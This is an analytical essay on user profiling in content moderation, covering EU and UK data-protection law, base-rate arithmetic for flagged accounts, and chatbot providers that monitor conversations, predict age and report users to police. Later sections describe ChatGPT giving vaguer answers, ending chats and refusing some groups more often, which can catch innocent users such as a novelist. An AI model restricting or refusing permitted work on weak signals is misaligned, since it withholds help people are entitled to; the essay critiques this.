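| Use of the profile | What Dana loses | Can the forum put it right? |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting a post | One post, if the forum misreads it | Yes, by restoring the post |
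| Sending her account to a moderator | Some privacy, because a stranger reads her messages | No, but nothing else need follow |
| Warning her | Some confidence, and she may write less | Mostly, by withdrawing the warning |
| Reducing her reach | Readers, perhaps without her knowledge | Only for future posts |
| Blocking a feature, such as messages to strangers | A month of recruiting players | Only if the season has not started |
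| Suspending her | Her contacts, her posts and the team's page | Partly, if her contacts are still there |

The order is only approximate. A week's suspension that the forum announces may harm Dana less than a year of reduced reach that she never hears about. The harm also depends on the person. The Ghent court took Vandendriessche's lost reach seriously because a politician relies on it, while someone who posts for three friends might not notice. Some chatbot providers now report users to the police, which can do more harm than anything in the table.

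The ICO expects services to weigh a tool's errors by what happens to the users it flags, so a weak signal may justify having a moderator review an account but not banning it.

### The comment or the commenter?

Mishra and colleagues (2021) argue that it is better for developers to use profiles to classify comments than to classify users. They worry that labelling users "can lead to unwarranted penalties", such as a platform shutting someone out of restorative conversations because they were abusive in the past. In these conversations, a person who has harmed somebody acknowledges the harm and tries to repair it.

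Suppose Callum spent a week insulting Ines, a teammate in an online game, and three months later she agrees to hear his apology. If the game has labelled Callum an abuser and blocked his messages, she won't receive it, whereas a game that classifies each message can deliver the apology and still stop a new insult.

A service that uses a profile to help classify comments can still delete a harmless one. Callum might write, as an apology, "I keep thinking about what I said to you", which a text classifier rates as 45% likely to be abusive. If his record multiplies the odds by four, the estimate rises to 77%, and a game that deletes everything above 75% will delete the apology. The same words from a player without that record would get through. But Callum can try again in plainer words, which he could not do from a blocked account.

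Ines also has an interest in what happens to Callum. If the game judges only his messages, he can send as many insults as he likes and it has to catch every one. With a classifier that catches 70% of them, 30 out of 100 will reach her. If the game instead suspends him after catching three, the average number that reach her first is

3 × 0.3 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.3

The calculation assumes that each insult is equally easy to detect and that Callum doesn't return with a new account. Even if he does return once or twice, Ines receives far fewer insults than she would if the game gave him unlimited second chances instead of suspending him.

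EU law already supports people like Ines in the worst cases, since Article 23 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. A platform must assess each case individually, considering how many illegal items the person posted, what share of their posts these made up, how serious they were and, where possible, what the person intended. In its 2025 draft guidelines, the EDPB welcomed these safeguards as a way to avoid automated decisions. It also reminded platforms to limit how long they keep the data, because Article 23 permits suspension only for a reasonable period.

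A suspension of this kind responds to things Callum did, and a moderator can show him the insults. If the game suspended him because a model rated him as similar to abusers, it would be acting on a prediction he can't disprove. Mishra and colleagues' objection is much more convincing against suspensions based on predictions. A narrower option is to stop Callum from messaging Ines until she lifts the block. That protects her and leaves the apology possible, but it doesn't protect anyone else he picks on.

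### One detector, three responses

A sanction based on prediction also has to cope with how rare abusers are. Suppose a social network has 10 million accounts, of which 10,000 are abusive. Its profiling tool flags 90% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

- Abusive accounts flagged: 10,000 × 0.9 = 9,000
- Harmless accounts flagged: 9,990,000 × 0.01 = 99,900
- Share of flagged accounts that are abusive: 9,000 ÷ 108,900 ≈ 8%

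The tool correctly classifies 99% of harmless accounts, yet eleven of every twelve accounts it flags are harmless. The effect on users depends on what the network does with flagged accounts.

If the network bans every flagged account, it removes eleven harmless people for each abuser. For 99% of its bans to be correct while it still catches 9,000 abusers, its tool could wrongly flag only about 91 accounts, or one in every 110,000 harmless accounts.

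A warning harms each person much less, but the network would still accuse 99,900 harmless people and would struggle to say what they had done. Mishra and colleagues suggest explaining a verdict on a comment by choosing a reason from a prepared list, such as a rule against swearing at other people, and highlighting the words that broke the rule. When a tool scores an account by its contacts and message rate, there are no words to highlight. A message such as "Your account resembles accounts we have banned" would not help a harmless user correct anything, and it would encourage a scammer to avoid detection by behaving less like other scammers.

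The network could instead have moderators review every flagged account. At ten minutes each, this would take 18,150 hours, or about a year's work for eleven people. Suppose they confirm 90% of the abusive accounts and wrongly confirm 2% of the harmless ones. The network then bans 8,100 abusers and about 2,000 harmless people, so 80% of its bans are correct.

This result depends on reviewers judging each account independently. If they trust the tool too much and wrongly confirm 20% of the harmless accounts, only 29% of the bans are correct.

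| Response to the 108,900 flags | Abusive accounts banned | Harmless accounts banned | Other effects on harmless users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban them all | 9,000 | 99,900 | |
| Warn them all | 0 | 0 | 99,900 receive an accusation |
| Review carefully, then ban | 8,100 | about 2,000 | A stranger examines all 99,900 accounts |
| Review hastily, then ban | 8,100 | about 20,000 | A stranger examines all 99,900 accounts |

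Having moderators review accounts is by far the fairest way to decide whom to ban, but it also intrudes on users' privacy. To limit this, the network could have moderators look at public posts first and open private messages only if those posts give them a reason.

None of the responses in the table affects the 1,000 abusers whom the tool did not flag. The people they abuse still need a way to report them.

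### When a score counts as a decision

European law treats a decision much like an automated one if the moderator merely follows the tool. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to face decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice reads this as a prohibition, so it protects Dana even if she doesn't object.

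The prohibition has three exceptions. A service may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A service that relies on a contract or consent must let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the decision. Decisions that use special category data also need explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

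Most milder uses of a profile fall outside Article 22 because their effects are too small. According to the guidance the EDPB cites, an effect is significant if it could change someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices in an important way, last a long time, or exclude them from something. A suspension can easily meet this standard, and the EDPB thought that some content removals could too, though deleting one joke usually will not.

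The same guidance warns companies against "fabricating human involvement". A review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the outcome, and sometimes does change it.

The Court went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a score predicting how likely the person was to repay. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only provided information and that the lender made the decision.

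The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, lenders refused nearly everyone with a low score. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, the duty to give applicants an explanation would have fallen on the lender, which could not give one, rather than on SCHUFA, which could.

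The ruling could apply to companies that sell risk scores. Suppose a firm scores accounts for dating apps and one app suspends every account that scores above 0.9. The firm's score probably counts as the decision even though the app carries out the suspension, so Article 22 would bind the firm as well as the app.

The EDPB's draft guidelines apply the same phrase, "draws strongly", within a single service. Under them, a decision to remove a post is still solely automated if the moderator draws strongly on a program's recommendation. This goes further than the SCHUFA case required, since that case concerned a score that one company passed to another.

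Neither the Court nor the EDPB set a figure for "strongly", but a service could measure how often its reviewers disagree with the tool. In the example above, careful reviewers would uphold 9% of the flags and hasty ones 26%. High agreement alone is weak evidence of influence, because careful reviewers would rightly uphold most flags from a very precise tool. A better test is to hide the score from some reviewers and mix in accounts that the tool did not flag. If reviewers who can see the score confirm many more accounts than those who can't, the score is influencing them strongly.

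Companies objected to the EDPB applying Article 22 to automated removals. In its report on the consultation, the EDPB says that the final guidelines recognise content moderation as a substantial public interest, and that the Digital Services Act supplies the safeguards required under the exception for decisions authorised by law. That passage concerns how services handle reports of illegal content, so it helps a service that automates its response to a reported post. It is much less help to a service that suspends users because of a score, since the Act provides no legal basis for profiling people to find possible crimes.

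Under Article 20 of the Act, a platform must have qualified staff supervise its decisions on users' appeals and can't leave those decisions entirely to a program.

### Britain's new rules and Europe's proposed ones

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The ICO says all the Act's data protection provisions are now in force, but its guidance on profiling tools still refers to the old article.

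Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if no human had a meaningful part in it, and services must consider how far profiling produced the result. Article 22B still generally bans significant decisions that use special category data, with exceptions. Other significant decisions no longer need an exception. Under Article 22C, the service must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and reach a human. Article 22D lets the government change some of the details by regulation.

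A British forum can therefore suspend Dana automatically because of her messages and blocks, as long as she can appeal to a person afterwards. A forum under EU law would first have to show that an exception applied. This difference matters most when a tool makes many mistakes. If the network in the example banned all 108,900 flagged accounts and half of the harmless users appealed successfully, about 50,000 harmless people would still lose their accounts. Some would not know how to appeal, and others would not think it worth the trouble.

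Britain's 2025 Act lets organisations rely on certain "recognised legitimate interests", including preventing crime and safeguarding children, without weighing them against people's rights in the usual way. But Article 22B forbids organisations from making significant decisions on that basis solely by automated means. A game that relied on one of these interests to look for groomers could not let an automated rule ban adults without a human decision.

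In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the EU's rules too, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would replace the general ban in Article 22 with rules that make automated decisions easier, according to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour. Companies could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. This could matter a great deal for moderation, because every social network's terms of service are a contract with its users.

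The EU has not adopted the proposal to weaken Article 22, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a first compromise draft among the member states dropped it. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks on the final text can start only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to do so in February.

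### How an aid to reading becomes a risk score

Article 5 of the GDPR requires services to collect personal data for specified purposes. This rule, called purpose limitation, also restricts how they may reuse a profile. Services can easily exceed this limit when they reuse a profile built to interpret posts.

Take a classifier that combines the words of a post with a profile of its author, so that it can tell jokes from insults. In the simplest version,

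log-odds of abuse = text score + author score

The author score is already a risk score, since it raises or lowers the estimate for everything that person writes. In a more complicated neural network, engineers can't read this score directly, but they can find it by running the same neutral sentence, such as "See you tomorrow", with each author's profile. If the estimate is 2% for most people and 30% for Callum, the difference comes entirely from his profile. The service can therefore rank all its users by risk, although nobody set out to rate them.

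A moderation team might start by using the ranking to decide which reports to read first. A few months later, managers notice that moderators often ban people near the top, and decide to limit those users' messages automatically. Staff may not notice that the purpose has changed, because the service has collected no new data. The bans are also weaker evidence than they look, because moderators had been checking the posts of people near the top first.

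The distinction between classifying comments and classifying users is therefore less secure than Mishra and colleagues suggest. A service that follows their advice and classifies only comments still holds the profiles it would need to classify users. They ask developers to state a profile's purpose at the outset, which helps only if the statement is specific. "To keep our community safe" would cover banning a user as well as interpreting a joke more accurately. "To help decide whether a post is abusive, and never to restrict an account" would give users and regulators a clear limit to enforce.

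When a service wants to reuse a profile for sanctions, the ICO requires it to update its privacy information and tell users before it starts. Unless users consent or a law clearly provides for the new use, that use must also be compatible with the original one. Compatibility is harder to argue for a profile built to avoid misreading people than for the reputation score in the ICO's example, which came from records of bans and blocks. The new use would work against the users the profile was meant to help, and the consequences would be more serious. The argument would be weakest if the profile included a guess that someone is gay, made to protect that person's use of a reclaimed slur.

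Engineers can make this kind of reuse harder by having the classifier return only a verdict on the post, keeping no log of what the author's profile contributed, and stopping other teams from querying the profiles. These limits are not foolproof, because the company can remove them.

The Digital Omnibus would also affect purpose limitation. EDRi (2026) objects that the Commission's proposal would treat any further use of data for research as compatible with the original purpose, without the usual assessment, and would widen the definition of research to include commercial work. A service could then try to describe training a new risk model on old profiles as research. The member states' first compromise draft removed the wider definition.

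### Can a profile wrong someone if nobody acts on it?

If the forum gives Dana a score of 0.6, below its threshold of 0.7, nothing happens to her. She may still have a complaint if, as the philosophers Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder argue, a belief can wrong the person it is about. They call this doxastic wronging. Most people would say she has no complaint, because we wrong others only by what we do to them.

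Basu and Schroeder's main example is a person with a drinking problem who has been sober for eight months. The person turns down alcohol throughout a reception, but the visiting speaker spills wine on their sleeve. At home, the person's spouse smells the wine and concludes that the drinking has started again. Basu and Schroeder think that the belief itself is hurtful, and that the spouse owes an apology for it even if nothing else follows. In her own work, Basu has argued that we fail people when we treat them as objects whose behaviour we predict. A user's risk score is a prediction of this kind.

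One objection is that someone who believes what the evidence supports has done nothing wrong. The philosopher Georgi Gardiner argues that when a belief seems to wrong somebody, the believer has usually made an ordinary mistake in reasoning. The spouse, for example, overlooked how often people spill wine at receptions. David Enoch and Levi Spectre argue that beliefs never wrong people, and that any wrong lies in the conduct surrounding them.

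Defenders of doxastic wronging often reply that morality affects how much evidence a belief needs. If a mistaken belief would wrong someone, the believer should look for more evidence before accepting it, so the smell of wine was not enough.

The two sides would often agree about profiling. If only 8% of flagged accounts are abusive, a moderator who concludes from the flag that Dana is a spammer has misread the evidence, and both Gardiner and Basu would criticise that. They would disagree if the tool were very accurate. Suppose 95% of the people with Dana's pattern of messages were spammers and she was an exception. Gardiner's view implies that she was unlucky. On Basu's view, she might still have a complaint, particularly if the moderator never considered other explanations for her messages.

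The idea is harder to apply to a number in a database. The forum's program has no opinion of Dana, and if no staff member opens her file, nobody thinks badly of her. Basu and Schroeder's argument depends on someone having a belief, so it seems to apply to the moderator who reads the score but not to the score alone.

Dana has other reasons to object to an unused score, whichever side of the philosophical dispute is right. Somebody could leak it, or the forum could lower its threshold to 0.5 next year and block her for something she did long ago. She still has the right to see the score and to have mistakes in it corrected. Article 22 would not help her, because nobody has used the score to decide anything.

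The forum does have one good reason to keep low scores, because they can help it find out how many abusers it misses. But it can do that with a sample of scores kept separate from people's accounts, and delete Dana's score of 0.6.

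## Chatbot providers that watch conversations and report users to the police

Dana's forum could ignore a score of 0.6 with little risk, because the people she wrote to could still block or report her. When somebody writes about an attack to a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, no other person is in the conversation to report it, and the person in danger may never have used the service.

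A chatbot provider has fewer kinds of data than a social network. It has no blocks, reports or contacts to analyse, so a profile depends on what the user writes and how they use the account. But people confide in chatbots, and what they write can be more intimate than what they would post on a forum.

The usual moderation actions also protect fewer people when a chatbot provider takes them. If a social network suspends someone who sends threats, the target stops receiving them, but if a chatbot provider closes an account, it only withdraws its own help, and the user can take the plan to another chatbot. To protect the target, the provider has to tell somebody outside the service.

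### From a flag to a referral

OpenAI described its procedure in *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026). Automated systems analyse what users write and how they behave, using tools such as classifiers, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. Trained staff then examine each flagged account or conversation in context, including patterns of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria. If they find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

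This monitoring is profiling because it looks at behaviour over time. Like services that look for grooming, OpenAI justifies it by pointing to patterns that no single message shows. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates from May that are meant to help ChatGPT recognise risk as it develops.

The company's threshold for going to the police has changed somewhat since 2025, when, as Gizmodo reported, reviewers could do so if they judged that a user posed an imminent threat to others. The April wording adds "credible", but it also makes the criteria flexible, so that a user need not mention the target, means and timing of an attack. This should catch more people who plan violence without spelling it out, but also more who only sound as if they are planning it. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticised the company for giving little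 detail about how it assesses cases.

Anthropic has published a privacy policy that covers disclosures it chooses to make and a separate policy that covers how it responds to government requests for data.

| Policy | When the company may give information to the police |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
| Anthropic's privacy policy, September 2026 | It honestly judges that it needs to share the data to avert serious harm to people or property |
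| Anthropic's policy on government requests | The authority has valid legal process, or there is an emergency that may cause imminent physical harm or death and quick disclosure may avert it |

Anthropic's privacy policy is the broadest of these because it covers damage to property and does not require the harm to be imminent. Someone who writes about smashing a former employer's windows next month could fall under it but would not meet OpenAI's standard. Users can learn from such wording what the company may do, but not how often its reviewers do it.

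OpenAI said in 2025 that it did not report cases of suicide or self-harm to the police. heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* quotes the company as saying that conversations with ChatGPT are "particularly private". The April criteria still mention only harm to others. For users at risk of harming themselves, OpenAI relies on crisis lines and, in rare cases, alerts to parents. It also plans a feature that lets adults name a trusted person for the company to notify.

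### More than 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company did not give the countries involved, the number of arrests, a figure for any earlier quarter or the number of conversations it had examined. The total also doesn't show what share of the referrals concerned real danger, which matters more because few of the many people who write about violence plan to commit it.

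The figure suggests that the company now contacts the police more often than governments ask it for conversations. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for content in the first half of 2026, or about 73 a quarter, and 28 emergency requests. The periods differ, and one request may cover several accounts. The page also lists 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation to NCMEC in the same six months. That is far more than the police referrals, but a known illegal image is much easier to identify than a plan to hurt someone.

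OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports in support. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The Brazilian authorities accused the farmer of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. According to the news report, OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

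His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only the man's own messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the police were missing much of the context. In a hypothetical chat, "I would start with the officers" could answer either "Which characters should die in the first chapter?" or "What are you planning to do?" A post on a social network may also lose its meaning without the thread, but ChatGPT's replies come from OpenAI's own product. The company may have reasons to prefer that nobody reads them, especially if they encouraged the user. OpenAI's own reviewers see the surrounding conversation, and investigators need it just as much.

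OpenAI may publish more figures. It promised a Community Safety Report every six months, with the first due in early 2027 and covering the second half of 2026. It said the reports would explain how it detects and responds to violence, and would include anonymised examples and "relevant data". It has not committed to publishing bans, error rates or referrals by country. It would be most useful to know how many people staff reviewed at each stage and what the police found after each referral.

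### Stricter answers after a warning sign

The October announcement also set new limits on what ChatGPT tells people, some of which do not require profiling users. For example, ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking.

Other limits depend on a user's history. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that if a user's recent chats contain warning signs of possible violence and the information requested could be misused, ChatGPT will answer more cautiously. ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation that suggests the user is fixated on violence or on seriously harming somebody. After it has ended several of a user's conversations, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account.

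This resembles the first use of a profile that Mishra and colleagues defended, which was to interpret an ambiguous message in light of its author. Suppose Tomas asks how a shop's alarm detects a broken window. If he spent the previous evening describing how he wanted to hurt the shop's owner, the question means something different than it would from a curious customer. A provider that ignored what he said that evening would give him the details.

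But suppose Tomas is writing a thriller and his villain makes the threats. ChatGPT may answer his question about alarms more vaguely and later end three of his chats, and OpenAI may pause his account. In April OpenAI said people may discuss violence in fiction and that it trains its models to tell the difference. It has not defined the warning signs, and in October it said it was still working on recognising them reliably.

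A vaguer answer means Tomas spends an hour in a library, so the provider can act on weaker evidence than it would need for a ban or a call to the police. But problems arise when the provider treats one step as evidence for the next. If ended chats count towards a pause, and a reviewer then reads the pause as evidence of fixation, the provider has counted one misunderstanding about a novel three times.

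### Guessing who is a child

OpenAI is also working to apply these stricter answers to users it predicts are under 18, "even if their chats show no signs of violent intent". These users will get less practical information about weapons and security systems. OpenAI says they can still use ChatGPT to prevent violence or find support.

The online game used age to protect children from adults, whereas the chatbot company treats a teenager with an unremarkable history as cautiously as an adult whose chats contain warning signs. One defence is that teenagers are more likely to act on impulse, but this would make their age a reason to suspect them. A better defence is that society already restricts children's access to some things, including weapons, without accusing any particular child.

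OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* explains that users go into this version if they state an age between 13 and 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. The estimate overrides the birth date on the account, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the system estimates age from signals such as behaviour and now keeps checking for new ones. Someone whom it first treated as an adult can therefore move into the teen version later.

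When the system is unsure of a user's age, it puts them in the version for under-18s, a rule that OpenAI (2025) set out before the launch. The system therefore needs less evidence to treat someone as a child. In an invented group of 1,000 users, 100 of them under 18, a cautious system might place 95 of the teenagers and 135 of the adults (15%) in the teen version. Adults would then make up 59% of its users. A system that acted only when it was fairly sure might place 60 teenagers and 18 adults there, leaving 40 teenagers without the protections.

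OpenAI has not published how many users its age-prediction system puts in the wrong age group. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) lists age prediction among the limits of the new version. An overall accuracy figure would not be enough to judge the system, because it would include easy cases, such as telling a 12-year-old's chats from a 50-year-old's, and the errors that matter are those around age 18.

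OpenAI can't learn the error rate from complaints either, because an adult placed in the teen version will notice the restrictions and may object, but a 15-year-old treated as an adult has no reason to. OpenAI could measure both kinds of error by inviting a random sample of users to verify their ages and comparing the results with its predictions.

It is also uncertain how well the teen version protects teenagers. In October the child safety group Common Sense Media called it an unacceptable risk after it failed tests in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). If the protections work poorly, the case for analysing every adult's behaviour to apply them is weaker.

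OpenAI has described safety and privacy as in tension here, but a commentary in Tech Policy Press questions whether people must accept that tension. The limits on information about past attacks avoid it because they apply to everyone, so the company doesn't have to guess anyone's age. Extending the limits on weapons to everyone would avoid it too, but hunters and alarm installers would lose useful answers. A provider could keep the restricted list short by including only information it would be reluctant to give strangers of any age.

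### Refusals that vary with identity

A provider openly varies its answers by age, but a chatbot could also refuse some groups more often without anyone intending it. If a classifier mistook African American English for aggression, as the older moderation tools did, speakers of that dialect would be flagged for "warning signs" more often and get stricter answers to later questions. They would see only an unhelpful reply and might not realize that the classifier had caused it.

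OpenAI's announcement did not break down stricter answers or ended chats by group, and the company has not listed what its first report will measure. Outsiders could still test for such differences directly by writing pairs of account histories that differ in one clue, such as dialect or a mention of a mosque, and asking the same questions from each. They would need about 2,200 questions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 5% and 7%.

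Testing a chatbot is easier than testing a social network's account scores, because the researcher sees every answer. The test would measure how the chatbot replies, but not whom the company's staff review or report. An audit of referrals would need the company's records and the ethnicity, age and religion of the people reported. With 200 referrals a quarter, only large differences between groups would be distinguishable from chance.

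### An arrest in Florida

On 30 September 2026 the local broadcaster WINK News reported that sheriff's deputies in Lee County, Florida, had arrested a woman after Anthropic reported her conversation with Claude. The details below come from the arrest report, which contains investigators' allegations, not a court's findings.

*Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included 'Threats'* (Dellinger, 2026) describes two messages that investigators allege a 30-year-old woman wrote to Claude. At 5:10 on the morning of 26 September, she allegedly wrote that she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office immediately. At 1:07 the next morning, she allegedly wrote that this was a last chance and that she had got a new gun. According to the investigators, Anthropic's platform looks for key phrases and potentially threatening content, and it sent the statements to human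 reviewers because they were severe. The reviewers reported the statements to the police.

If the allegations are true, this was a fairly easy case under either company's rules, because the messages named a target, a weapon and a time. The case also shows why reviewers look beyond one message. Buying a gun is legal and ordinary in Florida, and the second message would have been much less alarming without the first.

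The woman later said that she uses AI like a "diary", according to the sheriff. Constantin (2026), in *'You are never truly anonymous'*, and Dellinger report that court records list a felony charge, which carries up to 15 years in prison, and that the court set a first hearing for 2 November. As of early October, Anthropic had not confirmed its part in the case, according to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026). Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office*, counts this as at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August.

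The diary remark could matter in court. Florida's law covers threats that a person sends or posts "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person" (quoted in McArthur, 2022). A paper diary in a locked drawer would hardly qualify, but a conversation with Claude might, because Anthropic's staff can read it. On that reading, a violent entry in any monitored chat could be a crime even if its author expected nobody to see it. A defence lawyer could reply that the woman was writing to a program and sent no threat to anyone.

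The result of a referral also depends on which police force receives it. McArthur reported in 2022 that Lee County had used this law to arrest at least two dozen children since the start of 2020. The same message might lead to a conversation with a mental health worker in one county and a felony charge in another. A provider that sets its threshold by how dangerous a user seems should also consider how the local police are likely to respond.

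### Accusations of doing too little

In February 2026 an 18-year-old carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety team had flagged the shooter's conversations about gun violence, but the company did not tell the police because it judged that the conversations fell below its threshold for reporting. The flag came months before the attack, according to Wilkins's *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (2026).

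Victims' families sued OpenAI, and in September British Columbia sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, claiming that OpenAI could have prevented the shooting. Florida had sued in June, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to harms including a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Courts have yet to decide these claims.

The British Columbia case is the strongest argument for reporting more users. OpenAI's system flagged the shooter's conversations and a person reviewed them, but the company decided not to give the police information that might have helped them. Still, a reporting threshold can't be judged by the one flagged user who went on to kill. If OpenAI had flagged 5,000 similar conversations that year and one author attacked somebody, a rule strict enough to report that author might also have sent the police to the other 4,999. The courts would need to know how unusual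 the shooter's conversations were among those that staff reviewed, information that only OpenAI has.

The lawsuits also give companies a reason to report more people than they should. After a missed attack, a company has to answer to government lawyers and the families of those killed, but few people hear about a police visit caused by a mistaken referral, and the person visited may be too embarrassed to complain. A company that weighs only its own legal risk will lower its threshold for reporting, even if most of the extra referrals concern people like Tomas.

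### The fear that people will stop confiding

Some opponents of wider reporting argue that users who expect a police visit will stop talking about violent thoughts, including those who would never act on them and most need to talk. OpenAI accepted a version of this argument when it chose to keep self-harm cases private. Threats to others are different because the potential victim has not agreed to bear the risk for the sake of the writer's privacy.

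Monitoring would also detect fewer plans if people kept quiet. Suppose 100 people a year would confide a real plan to a chatbot, and its provider would detect 60 of them. If publicity about arrests led half of the 100 to keep quiet or use an unmonitored chatbot, the provider would detect only 30 at the same rate. Careful planners would probably be the first to do so, while someone writing in a rage may not think about monitoring at all.

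The argument assumes that confiding in a chatbot helps people. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to calm such conversations and guide people towards help. But several families have sued, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to or encouraged harm involving their children, which the company disputes. People may be better off not confiding in a chatbot that makes them angrier.

To help test whether monitoring makes users more guarded, providers could compare how often people mention violent thoughts before and after a widely reported arrest, in places where the news was prominent and places where it was not. A fall would suggest that people had become more guarded, but it could not show whether they had found someone better to talk to. Under Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, it also matters what users understood when they wrote. Telling them plainly about the monitoring before they confide would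 let them choose whether to do so, but it would make them more careful about what they write.

### What users are told, and what they can contest

Both companies publish when they may share data, but a privacy policy is easy to miss. A short notice in the chat when violence first comes up would do more to correct the belief that nobody else can read the conversation.

OpenAI lets people appeal enforcement decisions such as bans. Its published account of the process doesn't mention notifying users whose chats staff have read and dismissed, or users the company has reported to the police. Warning a suspect before the police act could put the target in danger. That reason for secrecy no longer applies once the police have visited the user or decided not to, and the company could then tell the user what it sent. Otherwise, someone the police never contact may not learn that there is a file on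 them. Users in the EU who think to ask could request their data from the provider, as Mekić did from X.

An appeal that restores a user's account cannot undo 54 days in custody, so the provider has to check a case before referring it to the police. For instance, a second reviewer could read the whole conversation, including the chatbot's replies, without knowing what the first reviewer decided.

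The milder measures are also hard to contest, because users can't tell when they've been applied. Tomas can see that ChatGPT ended his chat, but when an answer is vague, he can't tell whether the cause is his question, his history or an estimate of his age. ChatGPT could tell him, "I've limited this answer because of your recent chats", and offer a human review. Someone planning an attack would learn little from this except that they need to open a new account.

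Adults whom OpenAI has wrongly placed in the teen version have a clearer remedy. They can confirm their age through Persona, a company that verifies ages for OpenAI, but they have to give Persona personal information to correct OpenAI's guess.
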